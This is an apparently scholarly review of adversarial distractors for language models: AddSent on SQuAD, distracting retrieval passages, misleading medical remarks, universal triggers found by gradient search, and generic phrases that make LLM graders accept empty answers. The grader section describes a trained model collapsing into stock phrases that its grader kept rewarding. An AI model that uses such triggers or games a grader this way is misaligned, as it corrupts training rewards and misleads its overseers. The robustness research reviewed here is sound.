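| None | – | 75.7 |
| AddOneSent | Nothing | 43.4 |
| AddSent | Its answers to a few versions of the paragraph | 31.3 |
| AddCommon | Its answer probabilities, often thousands of times | 46.1 |
| AddAny | Its answer probabilities, often thousands of times | 6.7 |

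AddSent lowered the average score across all 16 systems from 75.4 to 36.4, and AddOneSent lowered it to 46.6. Jia and Liang had not used 12 of these systems while developing the method, so they had not tuned the added sentences to those 12.

People also took the test, and their score fell from 92.6 to 79.5 on AddSent. This drop overstates the effect, because AddSent counts the worst result from up to five versions of each paragraph and people make occasional slips on any version. On AddOneSent, which uses one version, they scored 89.2, a loss of 3.4 points compared with about 29 for the systems. Jia and Liang also read 100 of the sentences that had fooled BiDAF. Only one could pass for an answer to the question, and that was because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic".

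### What the errors have in common

In 96.6% of the cases where AddSent turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the system chose a span in the added sentence. If the sentence had only disrupted the systems, more of the wrong answers should have come from elsewhere in the paragraph. When people made new errors, they took the answer from the added sentence only 27.3% of the time.

The cases where systems still answered correctly also fit the word-matching explanation. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of the better BiDAF version's successes but 11.8% of its failures. AddSent changes at least one word of every question, so a short question loses a larger share of its wording and the added sentence matches it less well. Systems also did better when a phrase from the question appeared word for word in the original paragraph, presumably because the closer match made them less likely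 to choose the added sentence over the right one. A four-word exact match appeared in 41.5% of BiDAF's successes and 21.0% of its failures.

These are correlations, and questions that repeat the paragraph's wording may be easier. Comparing AddAny with AddCommon gives stronger evidence, since the main difference is whether the search can use words from the question. Average F1 fell from 75.7 to 6.7 with those words, but only to 46.1 without them. The second drop is still large, so word matching can't be the whole explanation. Jia and Liang did not test an ordinary sentence on an unrelated subject, which would have shown how much harm any extra sentence does.

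The rule they identified is a shortcut in the sense of Geirhos and colleagues. A SQuAD paragraph usually contains just one sentence that closely matches the question, so finding that sentence and returning a phrase of the right type works on both training and test questions. The rule fails when someone adds a second match. Sometimes the added sentence misled a system even without a phrase of the right type. Asked "How does Kenya curb corruption?", a system answered "corruption" after a crowd worker added the sentence "Tanzania is curbing corruption".

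As a copy-paste attack, AddSent is weaker on some of the properties set out earlier. Its sentences are readable, but nobody would normally write that Central Park has an NBC division. It is also not universal, because every question gets its own sentence, whereas later work on triggers used one fixed phrase for many SQuAD questions. The method for writing the sentences does carry over from question to question. Because that method follows from a stated rule, and most of the errors occur where the rule predicts, we learn more about the systems from AddSent than from a string of gibberish that causes more errors.

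AddSent mostly exploits a weakness that question-answering systems share. Jia and Liang tested the text they had made for each of four systems on the other three. AddSent's sentences lowered the average F1 to 36.1 on the new systems, close to the 31.3 on the systems they were made for. AddAny's strings lowered it only to 51.0 on the new systems, compared with 6.7 on the original ones, so much of AddAny's power comes from peculiarities of one trained network. Retraining BiDAF on similar sentences protected it from AddSent but hardly at all from a slightly altered version of AddSent.

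### Overstability and pasted objects

Jia and Liang call the weakness overstability, meaning that a system responds the same way when a change of wording alters the meaning. Such a system treats "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" as much the same. Jia and Liang contrast this with the oversensitivity of image classifiers, which give different answers for two pictures that look identical to a person.

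The contrast between oversensitivity and overstability holds for pixel noise but not for pasted objects. Pasting a traffic light into a photograph of a bee changes the classifier's answer to "fly". The classifier is oversensitive because its answer changes even though the bee is still there. It is also overstable because it treats coloured lights the same as evidence of a fly.

AddSent adds a sentence to a paragraph without changing the correct answer to the question. If the system then changes its answer, it is oversensitive to the addition. Jia and Liang instead call the failure overstability, because they compare the added sentence with one that would really answer the question, and the system fails to tell the two apart. The same two comparisons can be made for images, so the labels don't distinguish attacks on text from attacks on images.

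The second comparison is more useful for finding attacks. SNAFUE searched for this kind of resemblance inside the classifier, and AddSent produces it more easily by copying most of the question. Pixel noise can't be compared this way because it doesn't look like anything. The "station" and "pool" example from Mu and Andreas shows overstability without a distractor.

### Distracting passages in retrieval

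The systems of 2017 are obsolete, but language models now often answer questions from text that nobody has checked for relevance. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds passages related to a question and places them in the model's prompt. Some passages will be about the right subject but not contain the answer.

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how misleading such passages are. They gave a model a question q and an irrelevant passage p, and told it to reply NO-RESPONSE if the passage did not contain the answer. The distracting effect is the probability that the model fails to do so:

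DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

If the model gives NO-RESPONSE a probability of 0.1, for instance, the passage has a distracting effect of 0.9. To keep only irrelevant passages, the researchers used an NLI model to discard any that stated or implied the correct answer. This check would miss a passage that supports a different but defensible answer.

They then put one irrelevant passage next to a passage that contained the answer, and tested seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. With the right passage alone, the models answered 78.5% to 84.1% of the questions correctly. Adding a passage with a distracting effect below 0.2 lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 percentage points, and adding one with an effect above 0.8 lowered it by 5.9 to 11.5 points. The strong distractors hurt the largest model least, lowering its accuracy by 5.9 points.

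One of their examples closely resembles AddSent, except that the distractor is an existing Wikipedia passage instead of an invented sentence. The question was when the cartoon *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network, and the right passage gave April 2005. The distractor reported that episodes dubbed by another company aired on the same channel on September 29, 2007. Llama-3.2-3B gave the 2007 date. As in AddSent, the distractor offers an answer of the right type in a context with many of the same words.

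The scores for different models also correlated strongly, so a passage that distracts one model tends to distract the others. This suggests that the models share a weakness, as does the transfer of AddSent's sentences between models.

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) found larger losses when they tested seven reasoning models in *Lost in the Noise*. To each question, they added a random document, a random chat history or a "hard negative", a distractor that a language model wrote after seeing the question. The table shows two of the three retrieval datasets, both of which require combining facts from several passages.

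| Model | Dataset | No distractor | Random document | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MultihopRAG | 84.0 | 81.0 | 33.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Musique | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | MultihopRAG | 77.0 | 74.0 | 72.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Musique | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | MultihopRAG | 70.0 | 41.0 | 63.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Musique | 80.0 | 69.0 | 67.2 |

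Gemini lost about 50 points to hard negatives, which are written for the question, and only two or three to a random document. For DeepSeek on MultihopRAG, the random document did far more harm. On the third dataset, SealQA, Gemini lost almost nothing to either. The hard negatives are also weaker evidence than AddSent's sentences. Lee and colleagues describe filtering out distractors that help with the problem, but an insertion that preserves the right answer must also not contradict the evidence for it.

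Two papers that propose new retrieval methods include smaller tests of the same kind. In *UNREAL* (2026), retrieved passages did more damage than the same number of random ones, even with the correct passage present, and the gap grew with the number of passages. *RaCoT* (2025) describes adding passages that share words with the question but are irrelevant to it. Its proposed system relied on them less than the others tested, but still used them explicitly in 18% of its answers in one test and 24% in another.

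### Irrelevant remarks in medical questions

Medical exam questions allow a closer test of whether a distractor causes the specific error its author intended. In *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) used MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. For each question, they picked a medical term from a wrong option and had GPT-4o write an irrelevant sentence containing it. Some sentences used the term in a non-medical sense, such as saying that the patient's zodiac sign is Cancer. Others attributed a condition to a bystander, such as an aunt's fish that had a heart attack.

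Accuracy fell by between 1.3% and 17.9%, depending on the model and the type of remark. General open models lost nearly 11% on average, and proprietary models lost just under 4%. Models that scored higher on the original questions tended to lose less, and the most robust were reasoning models such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Much stronger models have since replaced these, so the best current models may lose less.

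GPT-4o's written reasoning suggests that it mistakes irrelevant details for clues. One question concerned a boy with a urinary infection, and the added sentence had him joke that a novel's plot was as twisted as single-stranded DNA. GPT-4o called this a "hint" about the virus and chose the option with single-stranded DNA, even though it noted that the virus it had in mind does not usually cause such infections. Odd details usually matter in exam questions, so a model may learn to treat every detail as a clue. This habit would be a shortcut that works well on MedQA but badly on a real patient's rambling account. However, written reasoning does not prove what caused an answer, and this explanation would need to be tested on ordinary clinical notes.

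Hong, Son and colleagues (2026), in *EXCISE*, made the remarks both stronger and explicitly targeted. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, wrote eight remarks for each wrong option and discarded any that pointed to the right one. It then answered the question with each remaining remark in place. Hong and colleagues kept the remark c that maximised

log P(wrong option | c) − log P(right option | c)

for whichever wrong option came out highest. Two doctoral students in geriatric epidemiology reviewed 100 of the resulting questions, and neither thought that any remark changed the correct answer.

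Each type of remark lowered the scores of nine open models, none of which had been used to select the remarks, by 19 to 32 points. The 2025 remarks lowered the same models' scores by about 7 to 13 points, averaged over the two types. Selection explains part of the difference. For the two models that Hong and colleagues analysed in detail, choosing the most effective wrong option and then the most effective wording each accounted for 3.5 to 6.1 points. These results are therefore close to the worst case, as AddSent's are.

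The added remarks appear to steer models toward a particular option. With a remark added, models chose the option it was written for 2.4 to 3.6 times as often. With bystander remarks, for example, Qwen3-8B chose the targeted option on 59.5% of the questions, up from 17.7%. Hong and colleagues also tried remarks that pointed to the correct option, and accuracy averaged over four models rose from about 65% without any remark to 78.5%, which would not happen if the remarks were only disruptive. Remarks pointing to a wrong option lowered average accuracy to 40.8%.

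This reversed test also clarifies the earlier experiments on attention heads. Hong and colleagues turned off heads of the kind that Niu and colleagues had linked to distraction. With misleading remarks, accuracy rose from 40.8% to 58.8%. With helpful remarks, it fell from 78.5% to 32.9%, well below the score with no remark. So turning off the heads made the models avoid whatever option the remark pointed to, rather than ignore the remark. When Hong and colleagues instead stopped later parts of the prompt from drawing on the remark, accuracy was about 65% with either kind of remark, as expected if a model ignores it.

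A remark had the most effect when the model was already close to a mistake. Hong and colleagues took the questions that Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B answered correctly without a remark and ranked them by how strongly the model preferred the right option to the targeted one. In the quarter where this preference was weakest, 57% to 78% of answers switched to the targeted option, compared with 10% to 25% in the quarter where it was strongest. All nine models also did worst when the remark came at the end of the case, just before the question, scoring 4.1 to 10.5 points lower than when it came at the beginning or middle. Position made little difference to BiDAF, which scored 34.3 when Jia and Liang put the added sentence at the start of the paragraph and used other fake answers, compared with 34.8 on ordinary AddSent.

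### Does similarity to the question still predict the damage?

In retrieval, a passage's similarity to the question still roughly predicts how distracting it will be. Amiraz and colleagues found that irrelevant passages near the top of the search results, which the retriever rates as most similar to the question, were more distracting than those further down. When a second program re-sorted the results to improve them, the irrelevant passages at the top became even more distracting. Better search may therefore return more distracting passages along with better evidence.

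But similarity alone does not make a strong distractor. Amiraz and colleagues also had a language model write four kinds of irrelevant passage. The least distracting kind discussed a closely related subject. One such passage, written for the question of when Abraham Lincoln was born, gives the birth date of his son Robert. This is nearly AddSent's method, with the same wording, an answer of the right type and a different person, and it distracts current models comparatively little. The most distracting kind on average tentatively suggested a wrong answer to the actual question, for example that builders may have used an encircling embankment to construct the pyramids.

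Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, separated the effects of wording and content more strictly, using five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each model had to find the river's code in a prompt that contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", surrounded by other text. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy stayed between 97% and 100% when the other text included statements in the same format about other things. It fell to between 25% and 52% when at least one statement gave the river a different code.

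Adding a second code for the river does not preserve the answer, because a careful reader could not tell which code is correct. The harmless statements are the ones that resemble AddSent's. The test is too easy to show that even small models have overcome overstability, because the prompt ends by repeating the right statement word for word up to the missing number, and exact phrase matches also protected the 2017 systems.

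In the medical questions, a sentence's similarity to the case does not predict whether it will mislead a model. Hong and colleagues compared a model's internal representation of each sentence with its representation of the rest of the case. In 78% to 93% of the questions where a remark turned a right answer into a wrong one, the remark was the sentence least similar to the rest, compared with about 15% expected by chance. Vishwanath and colleagues found that excerpts from a medical textbook often lowered accuracy, with changes from -10.3% to +1.9%, but that an excerpt's similarity rank made no significant difference.

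The medical remarks resemble one of the answer options. Sometimes they share a word with it, as when a remark about a parrot with teardrop-shaped feathers led Llama-3.1-8B to choose "teardrop cells". The model's reasoning text described the parrot as a red herring but then used it as a clue. A remark can also mislead without sharing a word with the option. In a question about a man who smelled of alcohol and slurred his speech, the added sentence mentioned that his aunt's friend carried candy because of low blood sugar, and GPT-4o answered "hypoglycemia".

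## Can one natural-sounding phrase mislead a model on any input?

AddSent and the misleading medical remarks need a new sentence for every question. A universal trigger, the closest text counterpart of SNAFUE's patches, is one fixed string of words that misleads a model on many different inputs. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, wrote a program that searches for triggers and tested it on several tasks. The triggers often succeed, but most are strings like "zoning tapping fiennes" that nobody would write, so later researchers looked for phrases closer to English.

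*A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) also describes universal attacks on image classifiers, in which a single faint pixel pattern changes the classifier's answer when added to most photographs. The original method changed 78% to 93% of answers, depending on the network. When an attacker optimises such a pattern for one class, such as "sea lion", people can make out something like a sea lion in it. Perturbations made for a single picture look like noise, so a pattern that has to work on most photographs seems to need what the network has learned about the target class. If text works the same way, trigger words should reveal associations the model has learned.

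### Searching one word at a time

The attacker chooses a target answer ỹ, such as "negative" for a film review. The program then looks for the trigger a that minimises

E[ L(ỹ, f(a; t)) ]

Here t is an input from the dataset, f(a; t) is the model's output when the trigger precedes that input, and E is the average over inputs. The loss L is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the target. If a trigger raises the probability of "negative" from 0.1 to 0.8, the loss falls from 2.30 to 0.22. The 2021 method for making image patches minimised a similar quantity plus a penalty for noise-like patterns. This objective has no such penalty, so it does not favour readable phrases.

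The search begins with a meaningless trigger, "the the the", in front of a batch of positive reviews. The model represents each word by an embedding, a list of numbers. Real lists are long, but suppose they have two entries and "the" is (0.2, 0.1). The program computes the gradient, which tells it how steeply the average loss changes as each number changes. If the gradient is (1, −2), the loss rises with the first number and falls with the second. For every word w in the vocabulary, the program estimates how much the loss would change if w replaced "the":

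(embedding of w − embedding of "the") · gradient

- "tapping", at (−0.4, 0.6), scores (−0.6 × 1) + (0.5 × −2) = −1.6
- "window", at (0.5, 0.3), scores (0.3 × 1) + (0.2 × −2) = −0.1
- "orchestra", at (0.9, −0.3), scores (0.7 × 1) + (−0.4 × −2) = +1.5

"Tapping" looks best, but the estimate assumes that the slope stays the same from one word to another. The program therefore runs the 20 most promising words through the model, keeps the one with the lowest loss, and moves to the next position. This method works even though a word, unlike a pixel, can't be changed slightly.

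### Film reviews and sentence pairs

Wallace and colleagues barred their search from using a list of sentiment words, so it couldn't just put "amazing" in front of a bad review. Adding "zoning tapping fiennes" to the front of positive reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%, and adding "comedy comedy blutarsky" to negative reviews cut it from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers did more damage. One word cut accuracy on positive reviews to 46%, and ten words cut it to 13%.

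For NLI, Wallace and colleagues put a single word in front of the hypothesis. "Nobody" lowered the accuracy of three models on entailment pairs from about 90% to 0.5% or less, and one model classified 99.43% of these pairs as contradictions. The triggers closely match the annotation artefacts in SNLI, since most of them rank near the top by pointwise mutual information (PMI) with their target answer. Wallace and colleagues also tested words chosen without a search, such as "no" and "tv", which have very high PMI with contradiction. Each lowered one model's accuracy on entailment pairs to below 4%.

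These figures make the models look worse than they are, because almost any added word can change the correct answer here, as "nobody" did in Mu and Andreas's example. Adding "sad" before "the ladies are cooking" suggests a mood that the premise doesn't mention, so "neutral", the answer that "sad" usually produced, is reasonable.

Contradictions are a fairer test, because a hypothesis that conflicts with the premise usually still conflicts with it after someone adds a detail. On these pairs, the most effective single words lowered average accuracy by only 8 to 19 points. Wallace and colleagues suspect the drop was small because the models tend to answer "entailment" when the two sentences share many words, and a fixed trigger can't increase the overlap for every pair.

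### What the question-answering triggers exploit

On SQuAD, the trigger contains the wrong answer itself. For "where" questions, the program fixed the answer "new york" and searched for words to put around it. Wallace and colleagues counted a success only if the system returned exactly that answer. The best triggers for BiDAF succeeded on 31.6% of "why" questions and 44% to 48% of "who", "when" and "where" questions. (The same search also found a string that made the text generator GPT-2 produce racist text.)

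They then varied a second set of triggers, which they had optimised on two copies of BiDAF to make them transfer better. The table gives the triggers' success rates against BiDAF in per cent.

| Text added to the paragraph | Why | Who | When | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trigger, at the start | 31.6 | 34.4 | 39.4 | 42.9 |
| Full trigger, at the end | 37.4 | 13.5 | 13.9 | 31.6 |
| Words around the answer shuffled (average) | 1.7 | 27.8 | 21.2 | 34.8 |
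| Answer among words typical of its surroundings (best of 20) | 0.0 | 25.5 | 29.1 | 19.9 |
| Answer alone | 0.6 | 13.8 | 28.6 | 16.9 |

The wrong answer alone succeeds less often than the full trigger for every type of question, so the surrounding words matter. The particular answer matters less. When Wallace and colleagues replaced "new york" with "los angeles" in the original "where" trigger, its success rate rose from 46.7% to 49.2%.

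Ordinary word associations explain only part of the effect. In SQuAD, "because" often comes just before the answer to a "why" question, and it appears in the "why" trigger. But triggers built entirely from words that often appear next to answers worked little better than the answer alone. Word order also matters, especially for the "why" trigger, although some shuffled versions of the other triggers came close to the original success rate.

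Another test suggests that BiDAF matches by answer type. When Wallace and colleagues cut every question down to its question word, so that "when was the battle?" became "when?", the triggers succeeded every time for "who", "when" and "where" and 96% of the time for "why". A paragraph may contain several dates, but BiDAF always chose the one in the trigger. So when a trigger fails on a full question, the rest of the question must be the reason. Unlike AddSent, a universal trigger can't copy the question's wording, because its author never sees the question.

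Some trigger words exploit only the peculiarities of one network. Deleting words from a trigger always made it less effective on BiDAF but could make it more effective on another system. When Wallace and colleagues shortened the "where" trigger to "where new york where where where", its success rate rose from 30.7% to 51.3% on a version of BiDAF with different word embeddings.

### A search confined to phrases like English

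Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, replaced the word-by-word search with a search through the output of a text generator. They used an adversarially regularised autoencoder. An autoencoder has an encoder, which turns a sentence into a list of numbers called a latent code, and a decoder, which turns the code back into a sentence. The adversarial part trains another network, the generator, to turn random numbers into codes that a fourth network can't distinguish from the codes of real sentences. Someone can then feed in random numbers n and get a new phrase:

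n → generator → latent code → decoder → phrase

Because n can change gradually, the program can adjust it to increase the classifier's loss on the correct answer. After each of 1,000 steps, the program pulls n back if it is more than a distance of 10 from its starting point, since extreme values decode into gibberish. The image generator behind the bee and traffic-light attack also kept the search among recognisable things.

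The program repeats this from 256 starting points and ranks the resulting phrases by

accuracy + 0.05 × GPT-2 loss

where the GPT-2 loss measures how improbable the language model GPT-2 finds the phrase, and lower totals are better. The most damaging phrase for negative reviews left the classifier with an accuracy of 0.077 and had a GPT-2 loss of 8.88, for a total of 0.52. The phrase that Song and colleagues selected left an accuracy of 0.086 and had a loss of 6.65, for a total of 0.42. Here a much more natural phrase cost less than one point of effectiveness.

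The table compares Song and colleagues' eight-word phrases with triggers from Wallace and colleagues' method. As a control, Song and colleagues also tried 256 phrases straight from the generator and kept the most damaging. Each figure is the classifier's accuracy in per cent.

| Inputs | No trigger | Natural phrase | Word-by-word trigger | Best unoptimised phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 89.0 | 27.0 | 15.5 | 43.2 |
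| Negative reviews | 82.6 | 8.6 | 2.9 | 39.7 |
| Entailment pairs | 89.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Neutral pairs | 86.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 8.0 |
| Contradiction pairs | 79.8 | 26.8 | 23.0 | 42.8 |

For entailment, picking from random phrases worked as well as optimising them, as we would expect if most added content changes the right answer. The contradiction result is more troubling, because accuracy fell by 53 points on pairs where an extra detail should not change the right answer.

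On reviews, natural-sounding eight-word phrases left accuracy 6 to 11 points higher than unnatural ones did, and the gap was larger with three words. For example, accuracy on positive reviews was 43.0% with "But neither the" and 18.9% with "drown soggy timeout". Song and colleagues say there is no inherent trade-off between naturalness and attack strength, because GPT-2 loss and accuracy were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.08) among their 256 candidates for one attack. But those candidates all came from a generator trained to imitate English, and the trade-off appears when they are compared with strings from outside it.

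The new phrases are only moderately harder to spot than earlier triggers. The words in the earlier trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" occur an average of 14 times each in the review data, compared with 6,700 for words in ordinary reviews, so a simple frequency check would catch it. The new phrases are closer to ordinary text in both word frequency and GPT-2 loss. Two grammar checkers found errors in the new review phrases at rates of 12.5% and 21.9% per word, compared with 15.6% and 28.1% for the earlier ones.

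Human raters who compared a new attack phrase with an older one chose the new one as more natural 78% of the time, or 61% when both were attached to real text. When raters judged single texts, they called 44% of the new attacks natural, compared with 23% of the older ones and 83% of real text. A new phrase such as "Will deliver a deeply affected children from parents" reads better than a jumble of words, but few people would write it.

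### Does the phrase work through its meaning?

The shorter phrase "combined energy efficiency" comes closest to a copy-paste attack. It is ordinary English and doesn't make a negative review positive, but adding it to negative reviews raised the share that the classifier called positive from 17% to 80%. By SNAFUE's measure, its success rate would be 63%. This does not show that the phrase is a stronger attack than a patch, because a classifier choosing between two answers is much easier to mislead than one choosing among 1,000.

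It is unclear why the phrase works. The classifier may have learned to count "energy" as praise, perhaps because reviewers praise films for it. But the word-by-word search put "energy" twice, along with "freshness" and "intellect", into a trigger that makes the classifier label positive reviews negative. So either the effect of "energy" depends on the words around it, or the other words in that trigger overwhelmed it.

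An optimised phrase may also work through hidden properties of its tokens. The program worked only with numbers, and among thousands of possible phrases it may have found one whose embeddings together happen to produce "positive". In the bee example, pasting in a photograph of a real traffic light ruled out the equivalent explanation.

The same test for text would use paraphrases. If meaning matters, "lower fuel use" should also make the model classify bad reviews as positive, and unrelated phrases of the same length and frequency should not. If the individual words matter but their order doesn't, "efficiency energy combined" should work as well as the original. If only the exact string works, the cause is probably a peculiarity of the network. Researchers should write the new phrases without consulting the model and report all of them, because picking the best of many would bring back the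 original problem.

Song and colleagues did not report such a test, but they tried their triggers on other classifiers. Phrases optimised on a small network lowered the accuracy of a BERT classifier by 14 points on positive reviews and 51 on negative ones. Phrases optimised on one collection of reviews lowered accuracy by 18 to 29 points for a network trained on another. The triggers therefore probably don't depend on a quirk of one network. But they could transfer because the networks share associations with single words, so the results don't show that the meaning of the whole phrase matters.

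A trigger can also be disqualified if it works by changing the input's meaning, because the right answer may change too. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) reports triggers for a fact-checking model, which decides whether evidence supports or refutes a claim. Of the 18 best triggers, eight were negation words such as "nothing" and "nobody", which reverse the claim. When the search also had to preserve the claim's meaning, it found triggers that fooled the model less. Requiring a trigger to preserve the right answer therefore weakens the attack, separately from requiring it to sound natural.

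*Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) claims to find sensible triggers that are also very effective. The method keeps only words that fit common grammatical patterns, such as an adverb followed by an adjective and a noun, and penalises phrases that GPT-2 finds improbable. The paper reports that accuracy on positive reviews fell from 91% to as low as 4%. This result deserves little weight because the paper appears to be a student project (its acknowledgements mention a project mentor), cites nothing newer than 2021 and measures success on the development set.

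But one of its main examples is "irredeemably disgusting garbage". A favourable review that opens with those words is no longer clearly favourable, so a classifier that answers "negative" is not obviously wrong. Simply adding "bad bad bad" lowered accuracy to 38%.

### Generic phrases that mislead grader models

Developers now use language models to grade other models' answers, and some generic phrases make these graders mark a response correct even when it contains no answer. A grader reads a question, a reference answer and a response, and says whether the response is correct. In training by reinforcement learning, its verdict can serve as the reward. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed the problem when a training run collapsed. The model being trained had stopped solving problems and wrote only short phrases of the kind that introduce a solution,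 and the grader kept rewarding them.

A range of graders then judged ten empty or generic responses, none containing an answer, on five sets of questions. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of them, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4% and o1 6.0%. With the worst combination of response and question set for each model, the rate reached 53.6% for GPT-4o and 57.7% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Newer graders may do better, but larger ones do not necessarily. Among Qwen models, those with 7 to 14 billion parameters graded accurately with few false acceptances, while larger ones accepted more.

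Zhao and colleagues tested a single-word heading as a response in four languages. On primary-school maths problems, GPT-4o accepted it 40.1% of the time in English, 25.0% in Chinese, 1.9% in Spanish and 0.5% in Japanese. The heading meant the same thing in each language, so its meaning can't explain the differences. Zhao and colleagues suggest that graders are more likely to accept responses with tokens that are common in question-and-answer data. Llama-3-70B accepted the heading at least 63% of the time in every language, but it also accepted 88.5% of blank responses, so its failure seems to have little to do with the phrase.

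These phrases replace the whole response rather than being inserted into it. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) tested both replacement and insertion, using strings found by automated search. As the whole response, the strings fooled six general-purpose graders over 90% of the time in 22 of 24 combinations of grader and dataset. Those rates count a success if any string in a large pool works, and a typical single string worked about 30% of the time. Adding the strings to a wrong solution had less effect. The rate was 58.1% for one specialised grader and 27.5% for a small Llama model, but no more than 23% for the Qwen and Gemma graders and zero for two other specialised graders.

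Li and colleagues also removed every string that contained formatting marks or words resembling a verdict. When the string was the whole response, the vulnerable specialised grader's false acceptance rate fell from 30.4% to 1.4%, so hidden formatting accounted for nearly all of its false acceptances. Qwen3-30B's rate fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%, because ordinary words fooled it too. The same kind of attack can therefore work through unusual tokens in one model and plain text in another.

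Retraining the graders helps. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 solutions, kept only the opening sentence of each, labelled these fragments incorrect and added them to 160,000 ordinary grading examples. The resulting 7-billion-parameter grader accepted 0.1% of the empty responses on average and still agreed closely with human graders. Removing the question from the prompt also cut false acceptances sharply on maths problems, but much less on general reasoning for the larger of two graders. Asking the grader to reason first and taking a majority vote was unreliable, and it raised a small Qwen model's average false acceptance rate from 12.6% to 40.4%.

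Li and colleagues retrained Qwen3-30B on their strings and cut its false acceptance rate on unseen strings from 98.3% to 0.4%. They then used the retrained model as a grader to reward a small model learning maths. Half of the ten training runs with the original grader accumulated at least 200 false rewards, while none did with the retrained grader. Most of the original grader's false rewards went to empty responses.

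Another option is to let ordinary software make part of the decision. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the grader extracts the answer from a response and a fixed program checks it. Without the program, accuracy on normal responses stayed at about 95%, but the grader accepted 15.1% of responses that had no final answer, more than it did with the program.

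## How do irrelevant facts change answers to maths word problems?

Maths word problems suit these experiments because each has one correct number as its answer, and a model's written working often shows what it did with the irrelevant fact. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added one irrelevant sentence to simple school problems, and the accuracy of OpenAI's code-davinci-002 fell from 95.0% to 72.4%. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, added irrelevant remarks about the objects the problem asks about, and some models' accuracy fell by around 60 percentage points. All of these models are obsolete, and there is little evidence on current ones.

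### Building GSM-IC

Shi and colleagues built GSM-IC (Grade-School Math with Irrelevant Context) from GSM8K, a set of more than 8,000 problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. They chose 100 problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve. Sixty of these take two steps and the rest take up to seven.

For each problem, they wrote or chose eight sentence templates, most with blanks for a person and a number, and varied three things:

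- **Topic.** An on-topic sentence stays close to the story. For a problem about buying tickets for fairground rides, one says how many kilometres somebody rides to the bus station every day. An off-topic sentence gives, for example, somebody's shoe size.
- **Names.** The person is either connected to a character in the problem, such as "Jeanne's father", or a stranger, such as "Ada".
- **Size of the number.** A number counts as in range if it is between one-tenth and ten times some number in the problem or its solution.

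Eight templates, ten names and eight numbers give up to 640 variants of each problem, and the whole collection has 58,052 variants. To limit costs, Shi and colleagues ran most of their tests on a random sample of 4,000, or about 40 per problem.

The researchers checked by hand that each added sentence was acceptable English and left the answer unchanged, which sometimes meant editing the question. One question, about how many cherry saplings Kim has left, referred to her as "she". After a sentence about Kim's mother planting potatoes, "she" could mean either woman, so they replaced it with "Kim". They also took care with sentences about money, since a reader might assume that a family shares it.

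The added sentences are not always plausible. According to the one added to a problem about the ages of Jessica and Claire, Claire's father was three times Jessica's age twenty years ago. Jessica is 24 now, so he would have been 12 then and 14 when Claire was born.

### Two kinds of error in one problem

In one problem, Maria buys soap at $8 a bar, and each bar lasts her two months. She needs 12 / 2 = 6 bars for a year, so she will spend 6 × 8 = $48. The model solved this correctly. Shi and colleagues then added "Every 10 months, Maria's neighbor buys a new shampoo and moisturizer for Maria's neighbor", and the model gave a different wrong answer with each of three prompting methods.

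Least-to-most prompting has the model split a problem into smaller questions first. With this method, the model wrote that Maria buys a new bar every 10 months, wrongly giving her the neighbour's number. It then calculated 8 × 10 = $80, multiplied by 12 and answered $960.

With ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, where the prompt contains a problem solved step by step, the model copied the irrelevant sentence into its working, then left out the fact that a bar lasts two months and calculated 8 × 12 = $96. When prompted to write a short computer program instead, it multiplied 2 by 12 to get 24 bars and answered $192. Neither calculation used the number 10.

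The $960 answer could come from the shortcut of using every number in the problem. School problems rarely contain unnecessary numbers, so this shortcut works on most of them but fails when someone adds an irrelevant one. A problem about a bank account fits this explanation even better. Lucy has $65, deposits $15 and withdraws $4, which leaves $76. When Shi and colleagues added that her mother's monthly rent is $10, all three prompting methods produced $66, which is the correct answer minus the rent.

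But the rule can't explain the $96 answer, in which the model ignored the irrelevant number and also left out one it needed. That error looks more like general disruption. Shi and colleagues describe misuse of the irrelevant number as common, but they don't count each kind of error, so we can't tell how much of the lost accuracy the rule would explain.

### Average accuracy and consistency

Shi and colleagues report two scores. Micro accuracy is the share of all variants that the model answers correctly:

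micro accuracy = correct answers / variants tested

Macro accuracy is the share of base problems that the model solves under every insertion tried:

macro accuracy = base problems with no wrong answers / base problems

If there are two base problems with 40 variants each, and a model gets one of the 80 variants wrong, its micro accuracy is 98.75% but its macro accuracy is 50%.

The table gives the main results in per cent. Text-davinci-003 was an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions.

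| Model and prompting method | No added sentence | Micro accuracy | Macro accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002, chain of thought | 95.0 | 72.4 | 6.0 |
| code-davinci-002, least-to-most | 94.0 | 77.5 | 18.0 |
| code-davinci-002, program | 83.0 | 54.4 | 5.0 |
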